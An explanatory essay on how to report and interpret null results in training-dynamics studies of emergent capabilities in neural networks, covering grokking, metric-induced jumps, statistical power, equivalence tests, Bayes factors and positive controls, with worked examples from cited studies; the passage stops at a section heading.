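# How to Report and Interpret Null Results in Training-Dynamics Studies of Emergent Capabilities

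## Emergent capabilities, abrupt transitions and four kinds of null result

A training-dynamics study follows a neural network through training to find out when and how it acquires an ability. Little of this is visible in the finished network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI has to ask why the model developed a behaviour as well as what it does now. Much of the interest is in abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Some studies looked for a sudden transition and did not find one, found it only under one scoring method, or could not reproduce one that others had reported. These are null results, meaning that the study did not find the transition, difference or internal change it looked for. The value of a null result depends on which claim it contradicts, and the literature on emergence conflates several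 claims.

### One skill, followed through training

Suppose a team trains a small language model for 100,000 steps. The model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At each step, it processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the training loss. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The team saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps, which is the checkpoint spacing.

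The team wants to know when the model learns to add three-digit numbers. It tests every checkpoint on a small benchmark, the same 200 sums each time. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is correct. This rule is the metric, and the percentage of correct answers is the benchmark score. The score stays at 1% until step 40,000, reaches 9% at step 41,000 and 73% at step 43,000, and levels off at 81%. The transition width, the number of steps over which the score goes from 10% to 90% of its total change, is therefore 2,000. Over the same steps, the training loss keeps falling as smoothly as before because sums make up a tiny share of the training text.

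Then the team trains the model again with another seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and data order. The jump now happens at step 60,000. In a third run, it has not happened by step 100,000, when the team runs out of money. If the team had saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, given credit for each correct digit, or trained only the third run, it would have reported something quite different about the same model design.

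### The scale axis and the time axis

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and conclude that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. When plotted against model scale, the score stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. Scale here means the number of parameters (weights) or the training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). On a benchmark of short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters).

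Each point on such a plot is a different model, tested once at the end of its training. The imagined addition study instead tests one model at many checkpoints. Most of the dispute over whether emergent abilities are real concerned changes across model scale, while training-dynamics studies examine changes over training time. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which predicts when a skill will appear within a run, calls prediction across model sizes "orthogonal" to that problem.

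Abrupt transitions during training can produce apparent jumps with scale. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 saved checkpoints per run, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded by the end of training, while some smaller models did not. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. If every model is stopped at the same step and its final score is plotted against its size, small models that needed more training score nothing, large ones score well, and a threshold in scale appears. A result by Du and colleagues (2024) supports the same conclusion. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language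 Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), Du's team tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that scores on several benchmarks stayed near random until the training loss fell below a certain value, largely regardless of model size.

Most arguments from the dispute over scale also apply when the horizontal axis is training time instead of model size. A metric scores a bigger model's answers the same way as a later checkpoint's, so the objection that a harsh metric can create a jump still applies. The objection that a test with few questions cannot resolve scores near zero applies too. Gaps between points matter on both axes, though a series of model sizes often has only a handful of points and a Pythia run has 154 checkpoints.

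Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids the confounding that affects comparisons between models. Wei and colleagues note that Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters at similar compute, and that better data may allow an ability to emerge at a smaller scale. Neighbouring checkpoints share their architecture, data source and seed, so a jump between them is easier to attribute to learning. However, all 154 checkpoints come from a single run, so the results may partly reflect chance in that run.

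In grokking, a network fits its training examples early in training but performs no better than chance on held-out examples, which it learns to answer only after much more training. Researchers see this mostly in small networks trained on closed problems such as modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after a division (7 + 5 gives 2 when the modulus is 10). These networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train them many times to test claims about sudden learning.

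### What "abrupt" can mean

Papers on both axes often call a jump a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition is a change such as freezing, where matter starts to behave differently and some measurable quantity jumps or undergoes a milder sudden change. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains why, strictly speaking, no finite system can have one. The properties of a magnet, for example, follow from a sum with one smooth, positive term for every possible arrangement of its atoms, and such a sum can have a break only if it is infinite. In a finite magnet, the magnetization therefore changes direction along a slope that gets steeper as the magnet gets larger but never becomes a true jump.

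A neural network is finite, and its training is a list of states, one per step. A smooth curve can pass through any such list of points, so a study cannot determine whether the underlying curve is discontinuous. It can measure how many steps the change takes relative to a stated length of training.

Stating a transition's length matters because the choice of axis changes how abrupt it looks. Linear axes make early transitions look more abrupt, and logarithmic axes do the same for late ones. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a grammar benchmark rises from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The rise takes up about 1.4% of the 286-billion-token run, but it fills 45% of a logarithmic axis that starts at 128 million tokens. For a late transition, Berti and colleagues cite three-digit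 addition scores of 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, with no model in between. That gap covers 93% of a linear axis from zero to 175 billion, but only about a third of a logarithmic one that starts at 100 million. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) raise this issue about the scale plots of Wei and colleagues, which show transitions on a logarithmic axis of compute.

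In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the physicists' term "phase transition" more strictly. They argue that a steep training curve at one system size does not establish a phase transition, and they apply a test from physics, which is to enlarge the system and see whether the change sharpens. They trained a network of fixed design on addition modulo p for 13 primes p and ten training-set fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. They then measured how far the variation in the network's internal activity had concentrated in a few directions by the end of training.

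As p grew, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity narrowed around a training fraction near 0.4. The peak in differences between seeds also rose with p, and a curve that keeps growing fitted those peaks better than the levelling-off curve expected from a smooth change. This is decent evidence, against one simple alternative, for a transition as the amount of training data changes. It does not show that accuracy jumps during any single run, because the comparison was across training fractions, not across time within a run.

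Many authors use "phase transition" more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a review of interpretability research, applies the term to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. A study that finds a gradual change therefore contradicts some papers that report a phase transition but is compatible with others.

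### Four null results and the claims they contradict

Four different outcomes go under the name of "no emergence found". The addition study could have produced any of them.

| Null result | In the addition study | Claim it contradicts | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability never appears | The score stays at 1% throughout | This model acquires the skill under these conditions and within this budget | More steps, more data or a larger model would bring it |
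| The capability appears gradually | The score climbs from 1% to 81% over 60,000 steps | The change is narrow relative to the run | Single problems or single components changed abruptly |
| The jump appears under one metric only | The whole-answer score jumps while the per-digit score climbs steadily | The jump is there however one scores the answers | Anyone who needs whole answers still meets a sudden change |
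| A predicted internal change is not seen | The score jumps, but the mechanism a theory names is missing | The skill depends on that mechanism | The model has the skill by another route |

A capability that never appears under one training setup may appear when a single setting is changed. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a network of about 12,000 parameters to compute (a·b + c·d) mod 10. None of ten seeds learned the task when the training set contained about 8% of all possible inputs. The same model learned it essentially perfectly with 40% of the inputs, so the earlier failures came from too little training data, not from the model's small size.

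The broadest evidence for gradual change comes from comparing models of different sizes. Berti and colleagues report an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. Because the analysis pools models of many designs, jumps at different sizes would look like a gradual slope. The finding is therefore evidence against a threshold common to all models, but it has little bearing on any one design. For change during training, Barez and colleagues cite work in which models acquired linguistic knowledge early and quickly, but factual and commonsense knowledge slowly.

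GPT-3's arithmetic is the best-known case of a capability that jumps under one metric. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that it improved smoothly when partly correct answers earned credit, though Berti and colleagues dispute how smooth the improvement is.

A null result about internal changes is informative only if it tests a theory specific enough to be proven wrong. Earlier work had found that a network trained on modular addition represents the numbers on a circle and adds by rotating around it. Ootani looked for this circle in the 12,000-parameter model and did not find it, although the model generalized and its outputs had the expected periodic pattern. Other researchers had already described networks that solve such problems without a clean circle, so the result contradicts the claim that the circle is necessary but doesn't cast doubt on whether the model learned the task.

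Howe's example is clearer because the prediction was recorded before the data existed. Howe expected a previous-token head, a component that attends to the token just before the current one, to form even when the training text contained no repetition. This head normally forms before the model can copy repeated sequences. In ten runs on text without repetition, the head's score never passed 0.061, against a threshold of 0.10. The null is believable because the same measurement detected the head in all 30 ordinary runs. However, it applies to only one kind of text. In a second artificial language, where the preceding token helped with prediction for other reasons, the head formed in all ten runs that could not learn to copy.

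Some experiments that find nothing fit none of the four rows. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) looked for a particular structure among grokked networks. In one configuration, no run grokked within the budget, so there were no grokked networks to examine. The paper lists that configuration as ineligible, "not as null evidence".

### What people build on null results

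A null result can lend support to a theory of learning that later turns out to be wrong. Wei and colleagues describe an example from Word in Context, a benchmark of word meaning on which the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute, so the null result was valid for GPT-3 but the explanation for it was wrong.

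In AI safety, the same inference is usually a forecast. A developer tests a model for a hazardous skill four-fifths of the way through training, finds nothing, and infers that the finished model will lack the skill, or at least that the skill will not appear without warning. Barez and colleagues object that a capability can appear with a small increase in scale or training time, so behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints offer "limited assurance about the final model".

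The developer's inference also assumes that a skill about to emerge would already show in the scores. In the Pythia runs of Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Among 30 small networks that differed only in seed, Howe found that the slight early rise in copying performance did not predict when the full ability would arrive (a correlation of −0.03). The formation of the previous-token head predicted it well, and came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of training. A null result from an internal measurement might therefore be more reassuring than one from a test score, provided researchers know which mechanism to watch. They mostly don't know this for the capabilities that worry safety researchers, and Barez and colleagues call this kind of forecasting underdeveloped.

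## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing happened

A null result counts against a hypothesis to the degree that the hypothesis made a positive finding likely. Suppose a team suspects that a model learned a skill in one abrupt transition, looks for the transition and finds none. The strength of this evidence is given by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding nothing if there was no transition, divided by the probability of finding nothing if there was one. Multiplying the prior odds that there was no transition by this ratio gives the updated odds.

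A study with 90% power detects a transition of the size in question nine times out of ten. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it finds nothing in 95% of cases without a transition and in 10% of cases with one, so a null result has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favor of no transition. Someone who gave the transition a 50% chance should lower that to about 10%. If the study has only 10% power, it finds nothing in 95% of cases without a transition and in 90% of cases with one. The ratio is then 1.06, and the same person should go from 50% to 49%. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, cites a convention on which a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong, so a null result is only moderately strong evidence even with 90% power. With 10% power, it would take 42 independent null results to provide as much evidence as one with 90% power.

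*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. If the treatments differed by a worthwhile amount, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. The usual false-positive rate is also 5%, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the null result was no evidence either way. The trialists still concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The paper also describes 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five reached significance, but the 24 trials together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Counting the other 19 as evidence against the drugs gave the wrong answer. This misreading is still common. Halsey estimates that around half of research papers report a non-significant result as "no effect".

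### What a study could have detected

Power always refers to an effect of a particular size. A study that is nearly certain to detect a jump of 60 points may be nearly certain to miss one of 3 points, so "the study had 90% power" means little without the effect size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that the study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

For many comparisons, a short formula gives the minimum detectable effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical chance error of an estimate. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for 80% of estimates to be significant, which adds up to 2.8. Suppose the team from the addition study compares two training setups with 20 seeds each, and final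 scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 9 points. Halving it takes four times as many runs, or 80 per setup.

The formula understates the minimum detectable effect if researchers count correlated measurements as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a minimum detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations for one test, whose interval, from −0.334 to 0.139, fell just within ±0.335. But the 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts, and measurements that share a prompt tend to have correlated errors. The paper acknowledges that the real detectable effect is materially larger. If measurements from the same prompt were duplicates, it would be about 0.54. Training-dynamics studies have the same problem if researchers count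 checkpoints from one run as independent observations. Power to detect a transition also depends on how closely those checkpoints are spaced.

Researchers should calculate power for the smallest effect that would matter, ideally before they collect data. Power calculated from the effect that the study happened to observe, called "observed power", is worthless because it is the p-value in another form, as Dienes (2014) explains in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*. A result of exactly p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50% whatever the study's design. Calculating power after the fact is legitimate if the effect size doesn't come from the study's own results.

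### Ruling out effects that would matter

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are unsurprising if the true difference is zero, but they may be just as unsurprising if it is large. Dienes gives two examples, both with an observed difference of 1 point. In the first, the standard error is 10 points and the p-value is above 0.9. In the second, the standard error is 1 point and the p-value is 0.32. The second is better evidence against a large difference, although many readers would take the first as the firmer null because its p-value is so high. The 90% confidence interval, the range of true differences that the data do not reject, runs from −15 to 17 points in the first case and from −0.6 to 2.6 in the second.

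Whether the second result shows equality depends on how large a difference has to be to matter. The researchers have to set this threshold, called the equivalence margin, before they see the data. If it is 5 points in either direction, the second result rules out every difference that matters and the first rules out very little.

The standard formal procedure is the two one-sided tests procedure, known as TOST, for which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, wrote a widely used guide. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the difference is zero and tries to reject it. TOST starts from the assumption that the difference is large. One test tries to reject the claim that the true difference is at or below the lower margin, the other that it is at or above the upper margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researchers may conclude that the difference lies between the margins.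 This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside them. (It is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.)

Lakens works through a replication of a psychology study that had found that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. The replication, with 184 participants, had set a margin of 0.384 and found a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale. The two one-sided tests (TOST) gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the replication could reject any effect as large as the margin. A study that runs both an ordinary test and TOST can also find a difference that is real but too small to matter, or get no significant result from either. Lakens calls this last outcome undetermined, and many small studies of training belong in that category.

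Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply the method to training runs. They began by comparing two ways to train an image model, scoring each by the probability that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. With two runs per method, the average scores differed by less than 0.006, which was within the margin of 0.01, but TOST did not establish equivalence (p = 0.33). Knopov and Shvai calculated that, at the spread seen between those runs, an experiment with two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance requires 12 runs per method, even if the two methods are identical.

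With only two runs, the standard error is large, and the estimate of the spread is so poor that the 90% interval has to extend at least 2.9 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.7 for 12 runs. A bigger test set reduces the noise from the choice of test items, but only more runs can average out the differences between seeds.

The method's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest basing it on the size of the effect that the theory under test requires. In their example, a drug weakens a muscle, and a possible explanation is that the muscle turned acidic. That would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so showing that any change was smaller than 0.1 is enough to reject the explanation. Similarly, if a theory attributes a 60-point jump in a benchmark score to one internal component, showing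 that removing the component changes the score by 5 points or less would be enough to reject the theory.

When a field's theories predict no particular effect size, Lakens allows researchers to set the margin at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. Dienes had already argued that a margin cannot come from the properties of the data or from a generic default, and for training studies Dienes is surely right. A team that can run only three seeds would get a huge margin, and could then call a 30-point difference negligible because it was unable to measure it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derives its margins from the data but is honest about what they show. It calls them exclusion bounds, meaning that effects at least this large are ruled out and smaller ones may or may not matter. Where a bound is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive rather than null.

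### Bayes factors and what the alternative predicts

The likelihood ratios at the start of this section used only whether each study's result was significant. A Bayes factor uses the data themselves, dividing their probability under one hypothesis by their probability under another. Dienes puts the hypothesis of an effect on top, so values above 1 favour an effect and values below 1 favour the null. By convention, a value above 3 or below 1/3 is substantial evidence, and anything in between means the data do not distinguish the hypotheses. If the theory allows any improvement from 0 to 20 points, the two results with a 1-point difference have Bayes factors of 0.64 and 0.17. Only the second is substantial evidence for the null, which agrees with the intervals.

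*Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) shows that a non-significant result may be no evidence for the null even when the study had high power, and may be substantial evidence for it even when power was low. For example, in a study with 90% power, the expected estimate is 3.24 standard errors from zero. An estimate of 1.9 standard errors would be non-significant (p = 0.057), but it would favour the expected effect over zero by about 2.5 to 1. In a study with 10% power, the expected estimate is 0.65 standard errors from zero. An estimate of 1.5 standard errors in the wrong direction would also be non-significant, but it would favour zero over the expected effect by about 3.3 to 1.

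A Bayes factor requires a prior, which specifies the effects the theory predicts and how plausible each one is. The result can depend heavily on this prior. Suppose two training setups finish with identical average scores and the standard error of the difference is 5 points. Against a theory that predicts an improvement of anything from 0 to 5 points, these data favour the null by 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Against 0 to 20 points the ratio is 3.2 to 1, and against 0 to 100 points it is 16 to 1. The ratio rises even though the data are the same, because a vaguer theory puts more of its probability on large effects that did not occur. A researcher who wants to support a null can therefore do so by describing the rival theory vaguely.

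Bayes factors are useful when nobody can defend a particular margin but earlier work gives a rough or maximum size for the effect. A study that reports one should show it for several reasonable priors on the effect's size. If the conclusion changes from one prior to another, the data haven't settled the question. Halsey's rule is to multiply the Bayes factor by the prior odds on the hypothesis, so two readers who start with different odds can accept the same factor and still disagree about whether the effect exists.

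### No successes in n runs

Some null results are counts of zero, such as when no run grokked or no sample was correct. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest success rate that the data do not reject at the 5% level.

| Runs, all without success | Highest success rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
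|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 128 | 2.3% |

Three failed seeds are compatible with a training setup that works more than half the time. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small drug trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no adverse effects. The ten seeds that failed to learn in Ootani's experiment with 8% of the inputs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

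The bound applies only to the conditions that the researchers tested, including the length of training. In one configuration of the replica-overlap study of grokking, 11 of 16 networks grokked within 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the first at epoch 28,861. If the researchers had stopped at epoch 28,000, they would have counted 0 of 16 and calculated an upper limit of 17%. That limit would have been fair for how often this configuration groks by epoch 28,000, but far too low for how often it groks at all.

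### Positive controls and three verdicts

Every calculation so far assumes that the instrument measures what it should. A positive control checks this by applying the instrument to a case where the effect is known to exist. Howe's 30 ordinary runs were the positive control for the null result about previous-token heads.

A more informative control plants effects of several sizes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) tests whether extra descriptors of a checkpoint carry information beyond conventional measurements, and reports a negative result. The whole analysis was then rerun with a known signal added to the descriptors at increasing strengths. Detection became reliable only when the added signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the descriptors' own. The negative result is therefore evidence only against signals of the planted kind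 at that strength or above, and the paper makes no claim about weaker ones.

A control sometimes shows that a measure cannot detect what it is meant to detect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether a language model's internal direction for refusing a request lies within the set of directions that represent moral content. At the position in the text where the model decides whether to refuse, known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47 on the overlap measure, below the threshold of 0.557 set by random directions. The threshold was so high because activity at that position has only about 15 effective dimensions, so random directions overlap with almost anything. Since the measure missed even known moral directions, a low score for the refusal direction would not show that it lacks moral content.

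A control can also fail, and a missed detection then doesn't show that the method is insensitive. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a method on Pythia models by removing the direction that a model uses for a concept. In one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, the method detected the removal only 7% of the time. But in 93% of those cases the removal had hurt prediction of the concept less than prediction of other text, so there was no proper effect to detect. The paper used the control only in the two layers where the removal had worked, both in a smaller model, and the method detected it there in 79% and 100% of cases.

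A null result can therefore end in one of three verdicts, and the validity of the instrument comes first.

| Verdict | Did the instrument measure the right thing? | Would it probably have detected the effect? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported null | Yes | Yes | An effect of the stated size is unlikely |
| Uninformative null | Yes | No | Effects of that size remain open |
| No verdict | No, or nobody knows | The question does not arise | Neither null nor positive findings count |

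More runs can rescue an uninformative null. They do nothing for an invalid instrument, except to make its wrong answers more precise.

### A grokking study that ended without a verdict

Opus and Lu had both problems in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*. They trained 64 small networks on modular addition, 16 in each of four configurations, and preregistered their analysis, recording its rules before the data existed. They wanted to test whether the distribution of similarities between pairs of networks changes shape when the networks grok. The idea came from the physics of disordered magnets. If independently trained networks settle into several distinct families of solutions, the similarities should form several clusters instead of one. They could analyse only one configuration, because the others had too few networks with both a "before" and an "after" checkpoint.

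Comparing two networks weight by weight requires aligning their hidden units first, because the units have no natural order. If two units are swapped along with their connections and biases (the constants added to each unit's input), the network still computes the same function, but its weights and biases are listed in a different order. Opus and Lu's program reordered the units of one network to match the other, but it moved only the weights, not the biases. The reordered network therefore computed a different function from the original, and this error affected every similarity score in the main analysis.

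The program passed its positive control, in which it scrambled a copy of a network and then restored it, raising the similarity from −0.010 to 1.000000. But it did the scrambling with the same faulty routine, so the control showed only that the routine could reverse its own scrambling. A positive control has to be able to fail when the instrument is faulty. Comparing the network's outputs on the same inputs before and after reordering would have exposed the fault.

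The registered outcome was "undetermined", though a different rule triggered it. The preregistration required similarity scores calculated at two levels of numerical precision to agree to within one part in a million. All 120 pairs failed, both before and after grokking. The failure was probably harmless, because the tolerance was about 57 times tighter than the rounding error expected from sums over 227,313 weights, and the alignments were identical at both precisions. "Undetermined" was still the right outcome, although the rule that produced it was badly set and the serious defect was found in a later audit.

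Without that rule, the paper could easily have reported a null result. Its main statistic, Hartigan's dip, measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak. Under a criterion that Opus and Lu added after seeing the data, the 95% interval for the change in the dip ran from −0.017 to 0.034, which includes zero. The preregistration required a power calculation before the analysis, but they ran it only afterwards. In simulations, the dip test detected nothing at separations of 0, 0.01 or 0.02. A test that comes out negative whether or not there is an effect has a likelihood ratio of 1, as in the bleeding trial. Opus and Lu therefore call the interval uninformative.

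The dip test found nothing, but the standard deviation of the similarity scores grew by a factor of 5.6 across the transition. In the simulations, a test of that ratio had full power at the observed size. This growth should not be treated as the positive finding that the dip test missed, because the quality of the faulty alignment may differ between networks that have grokked and networks that have not, which could widen the distribution even if the solutions stayed the same. The simulations also took their scale from the faulty scores.

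### A null result with its power stated

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a better-founded null in *Phantom Gains*. They asked whether a language model that trains on its own answers learns to solve problems it could not solve before. They put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of this self-training, with a filter that kept, for example, only the answers on which most of the model's attempts agreed. They tested it on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, with 128 attempts at each. As a positive control, they also trained the same model on answers from a stronger model.

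The control worked. Training on the stronger model's answers produced a detectable improvement on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model solved rarely or never, depending on the seed. Self-training did so on 0 to 2. When the researchers treated an evaluation of the untrained model as if it came from the trained one, the test detected no improvement in any of 11 repetitions.

They also published the test's power for a problem that the original model had never solved. The columns give the true success rate after training.

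| Evaluations of the original model pooled | Correct answers needed, of 128 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0% | 1% | 9% | 46% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4% | 25% | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| 5 | 3 | 14% | 47% | 74% | 96% | 100% |
| 11 | 2 | 37% | 73% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

The test would detect only 9% of problems whose success rate rose from zero to 3% if it used one evaluation as the baseline, but 90% if it used all eleven. The extra evaluations were already available because every training run had begun by testing the same untrained model. With all eleven, the test has 80% power to detect a true success rate of 2.4%, and Xu and colleagues present their null result as a bound, reporting that no form of self-training lifted a never-solved problem above roughly that rate.

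This is much more useful than "no improvement", but slightly overstated. A minimum detectable effect is the size of effect a test would usually catch, not an upper limit on what happened. The test doesn't count one correct answer in 128 as an improvement, yet that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their seed-by-seed results also include one detected improvement on a never-solved problem in a second majority-vote run, and one in a run that kept only answers known to be correct. The bound therefore fits the main majority-vote run better than self-training as a whole.

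In the same study, a test with ten harmful requests suggested that self-training had lowered the model's refusal rate by 10 points. The researchers enlarged the test to 50 requests and ran it three times on the same saved checkpoints. For majority-vote training, the changes were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the second was statistically significant. Even the larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so the researchers claim neither that the refusal rate fell nor that it held steady.

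Xu and colleagues applied the same standard when deciding whether to run another experiment. They needed about 249 changed problems per method to compare how many previously solved problems a model could no longer solve after each of two training methods. Testing a second model at a feasible scale would have yielded only 60 to 90. They left the experiment out because a null result would have been uninformative.

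## Jumps that appear under one metric and not another

The same model outputs can show an abrupt transition under one metric and a gradual change under another. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains many of the emergent abilities reported up to then. Their evidence came from now-obsolete models such as GPT-3 and LaMDA and concerned changes with model size, but the argument also applies to changes across checkpoints.

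### How a smooth change can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that larger models get steadily better at predicting single tokens. For illustration, they let the loss per token fall as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, and c > 0 and α < 0 are constants. The loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. So p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. The argument would work as well with any other smooth curve for p.

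Benchmarks rarely report p. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy ≈ p^L

Token edit distance gives partial credit. It is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving insertions and deletions aside, each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected distance is

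edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Edit distance is a straight line in p, and accuracy is a steep curve. For answers of five tokens:

| Per-token probability p | Accuracy, p^5 | Edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the average number of wrong tokens falls by one. Accuracy rises by 3 points in the first step, 14 in the second and 42 in the third. Someone who sees only the accuracy would conclude that the model could not do the task at first and then learned it quickly.

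Multiple-choice accuracy distorts p in another way. A question counts as correct if the right option gets the highest probability, so the score is discontinuous in p. With two options, a p of 0.49 scores 0 and a p of 0.51 scores 1.

The remaining assumptions concern the data. Tests often have too few questions to register the low accuracy of weak models, which then score zero. Researchers also have few large models, so the steep part of the curve may consist of one or two points. A score can therefore jump without a sudden change in the model. This claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and the paper's limitations section states that language models may still have emergent abilities.

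The formula also limits how much suddenness the metric can create. If p rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a training run, its transition width is 80% of the run. The width of p^L is 35% of the run for answers of 5 tokens, 10% for 20 tokens and 2% for 100 tokens. Requiring every token to be right can therefore make steady progress look abrupt if the answers are long, but with 5 tokens it makes the rise only about twice as steep. A threshold can make the score on a single question jump instantly, however steady the progress. A benchmark score averages many questions, though, so steady progress makes it jump only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same time.

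### What the rescoring found

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size, while the edit distance of the same answers improved smoothly. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, consistent with p^L.

They then counted the metrics under which jumps occur on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. One measure was an emergence score, the range of a model family's scores divided by the typical step from one model to the next. Task scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 give an emergence score of 58, because the typical step is 1 point. Five scores spread evenly over the same range give 4. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a hand-annotated list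 of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right.

The 92% figure would be weak evidence if nearly all BIG-Bench scores used those two metrics. The paper responds that BIG-Bench often scores one task under several metrics, and that the other metrics show no jump. That helps, but comparing metrics directly on fixed tasks gives better evidence, and the paper does this for LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped with size, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

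In the last experiment, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. As they enlarged a network that compresses and reconstructs images, its average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a cutoff, the count jumped. Image classifiers showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These results show that a metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that the metric produced the jumps in language models.

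The paper also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure of a million is too high for these numbers). A few of these combinations would show an abrupt jump by chance.

### Scores of zero on small tests

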